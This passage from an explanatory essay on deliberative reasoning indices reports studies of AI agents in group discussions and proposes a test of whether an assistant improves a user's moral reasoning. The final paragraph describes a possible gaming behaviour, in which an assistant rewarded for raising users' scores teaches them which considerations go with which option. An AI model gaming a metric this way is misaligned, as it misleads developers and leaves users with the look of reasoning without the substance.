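Veri simulated groups that answered entirely at random. On the standard index, groups of 30 averaged about 0.39 and groups of 100 about 0.68, scores that would look like good reasoning in a real forum. Veri's correction discounts the apparent consistency when both correlations are weaker than 0.2, and most heavily when both are close to zero. In the simulations it lowered the averages as intended, to 0.13 for groups of 30 and −0.09 for groups of 100, although the formula printed in the paper would raise scores where it should discount them.

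The correction made little difference to the results from real forums, where people do not answer at random. In a forum in Winterthur, Switzerland, the standard index rose from 0.22 to 0.54 and the corrected index from 0.22 to 0.52. In an assembly on Swiss health costs, the standard index rose from 0.26 to 0.27 and the corrected index from 0.17 to 0.20.

The size of the problem depends on how researchers calculate the correlations. In Veri's simulations, each correlation was between one consideration and one option across many people, while Niemeyer and colleagues compare people in pairs. With 30 considerations and five options, random answers should score only about 0.1 when people are compared in pairs, however large the group is. Researchers could avoid confusion by running random answers through their own calculation and publishing that score next to the one from participants' answers.

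### Discussions among AI agents

A discussion can score well on the DQI without improving the DRI much. Flechtner's 2026 paper gives evidence of this from groups of five AI agents using leading models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The 12 topics came from real citizens' assemblies, so the agents' results could be compared with people's. In 1,320 of the 1,980 runs, the agents discussed a topic for two rounds. In the other 660, they only answered the survey twice, which showed how much their answers varied without discussion.

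The agents averaged 2.94 on an automated version of the DQI that runs from 0 to 4, while people in a European deliberative poll averaged 2.98. The agents gave reasons, acknowledged one another and were rarely rude. But even when their instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation, discussion raised their DRI by only about 0.03, compared with about 0.10 in the human assemblies.

The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on more ethically contested topics, including Swiss healthcare and begging in Uppsala. Swiss healthcare may be a hard topic, since Veri's figures show that people hardly improved on it either. Results for single topics are uncertain, and the margins of error for the agents' and people's average gains overlap. Flechtner's formula also leaves out Veri's correction, which Veri recommends particularly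 for answers from AI models.

One likely reason for the small gains is that the agents had little to reconcile. Their initial opinions were only about a third as varied as people's, and they mostly elaborated on a position they already shared. In a small follow-up of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents different outlooks based on real participants' answers. This made their opinions more varied than people's, but the index still did not improve. The agents moved closer together on the considerations but not on what to do, while people in the human assemblies moved closer on both, especially on what to do. Flechtner concludes that the agents tended to fit their values to their preferred policies, which is also the less flattering explanation of the siblings' numbers.

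A conversation between a person and a model is different because the person may bring a view that the model would not have produced. Flechtner thinks models can properly support people's reasoning, for instance by raising considerations they have missed. But a model that describes two views fluently has not necessarily weighed them against each other. The study did not test whether people reason better after talking with a model.

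### Thinking alone

When participants change their minds during a discussion, the discussion may not be the cause. Jang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with groups of six AI agents, three on each side of a policy question. Over three rounds, 35–50% of the agents changed sides, and their replies became more responsive to one another. The researchers then ran the same agents again, but let each see only its own earlier contributions. For five of the six models tested, the groups ended with nearly the same split as they had when the agents could read one another's replies.

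Discussion had a small effect, mostly on the one question that had divided the agents when they answered alone. Much of the other change in their positions seems to have come from the agents' own text. When the researchers restated an agent's starting position in a single line, it became much less likely to change sides. When they showed agents an opposing argument labelled as their own previous turn, 81–93% switched, depending on the model. Batra and colleagues likewise found that a model leans towards an opinion labelled as its own.

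People may respond to one another much more than these agents did. Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of people who had answered the survey that organisers used to select the South Korean panel, but the agents did not reproduce the panel's opinions or how those opinions changed. The control is still a good idea for experiments with people. A user who spends 20 minutes writing about the pork may realise without any help that the argument about plans would also excuse killing a dog, so an assistant shouldn't get credit just because the user realised this during a conversation with it.

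### A test for one person and one assistant

No existing measure was designed for a private moral conversation, but researchers could assemble one from these parts. They could recruit several hundred people with different views about eating well-kept pigs, and randomly assign each person to talk with an assistant for 20 minutes or write about the question alone for the same time. Several groups could talk to assistants that follow different approaches, such as looking for the crux of the disagreement or arguing back, so that researchers could compare them.

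Each person rates about 20 considerations and ranks five options before and after the conversation. Researchers could write the list of considerations by adapting the method in Flechtner's 2025 thesis, which uses a language model to draft statements from news articles before people make the final selection. That would save a lot of work, though news articles might not include a consideration that mostly comes up in families.

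The score compares pairs of people, so the researchers would also need a panel of perhaps 50 people who had already discussed the subject. They could then calculate the user's score from the gaps between the user and each panel member. Niemeyer and colleagues calculate scores for individual members of a forum this way, and Flechtner describes a study that compared 54 AI models with people who had taken part in forums. The panel needs to have discussed the subject because otherwise a clear-headed user could score badly against a muddled panel. A low score might still reflect an unusual outlook, such as a religious view of animals that nobody on the panel shares, so researchers should read it alongside the other results.

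Before the conversation, each person names their crux, a belief their conclusion depends on, and estimates how sure of the conclusion they would be without it. If that belief changes, researchers can check the prediction. They should ask for the crux again at the end, because a person who finds a better one has also made progress.

One measure is how well people can argue for the view they reject. Each person writes the best case for that view before and after the session, and people who hold the view judge whether they would sign it. The judges shouldn't know whether the writer had talked to an assistant or whether the text was written before or after the session. Researchers could mix in statements by people who really hold the view, to see how often the judges would sign those.

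In a follow-up about a month later, participants repeat the ratings and explain their views again. This would show whether any change had lasted, but researchers would still need the other tests to tell whether reasons or pressure caused it.

| Part of the test | What researchers have tried | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings before and after | Niemeyer and colleagues used them in 19 forums | Scoring a user against a panel after a private conversation |
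| The crux | Forecasters named cruxes about future events | Checking cruxes about values |
| The other side's case | Forecasters could state their opponents' best arguments | Having opponents judge it without knowing who wrote it or when |
| The follow-up | Experiments have found changes of mind that lasted weeks or months | Repeating the ratings and explanations after a moral conversation |
| Thinking alone | Jang and colleagues tried it with AI agents | Comparing it with an assistant's help on a moral question |

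The ratings have the strongest support, but only for groups. A pilot study would have to show that a single user's score is stable, perhaps by asking people to fill in the survey twice, a week apart, with no conversation in between.

The comparison with solitary writing would affect how researchers interpret every other result. Suppose the average score rises by 0.10 after talking to an assistant and by 0.08 after writing alone. Only 0.02 of the gain could be attributed to the assistant. If the people who talked also got much better at stating the other side's case, the index would not capture that benefit. Researchers should therefore report the results separately instead of adding them into one total.

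The test is too long for everyday use, and developers should be careful about using it to train assistants. If they rewarded an assistant for raising users' scores, the assistant could just teach users which considerations usually go with which option. A user who wanted the pork would learn to rate a pig's lost months as unimportant, and their score would rise even though they had never thought about those months.
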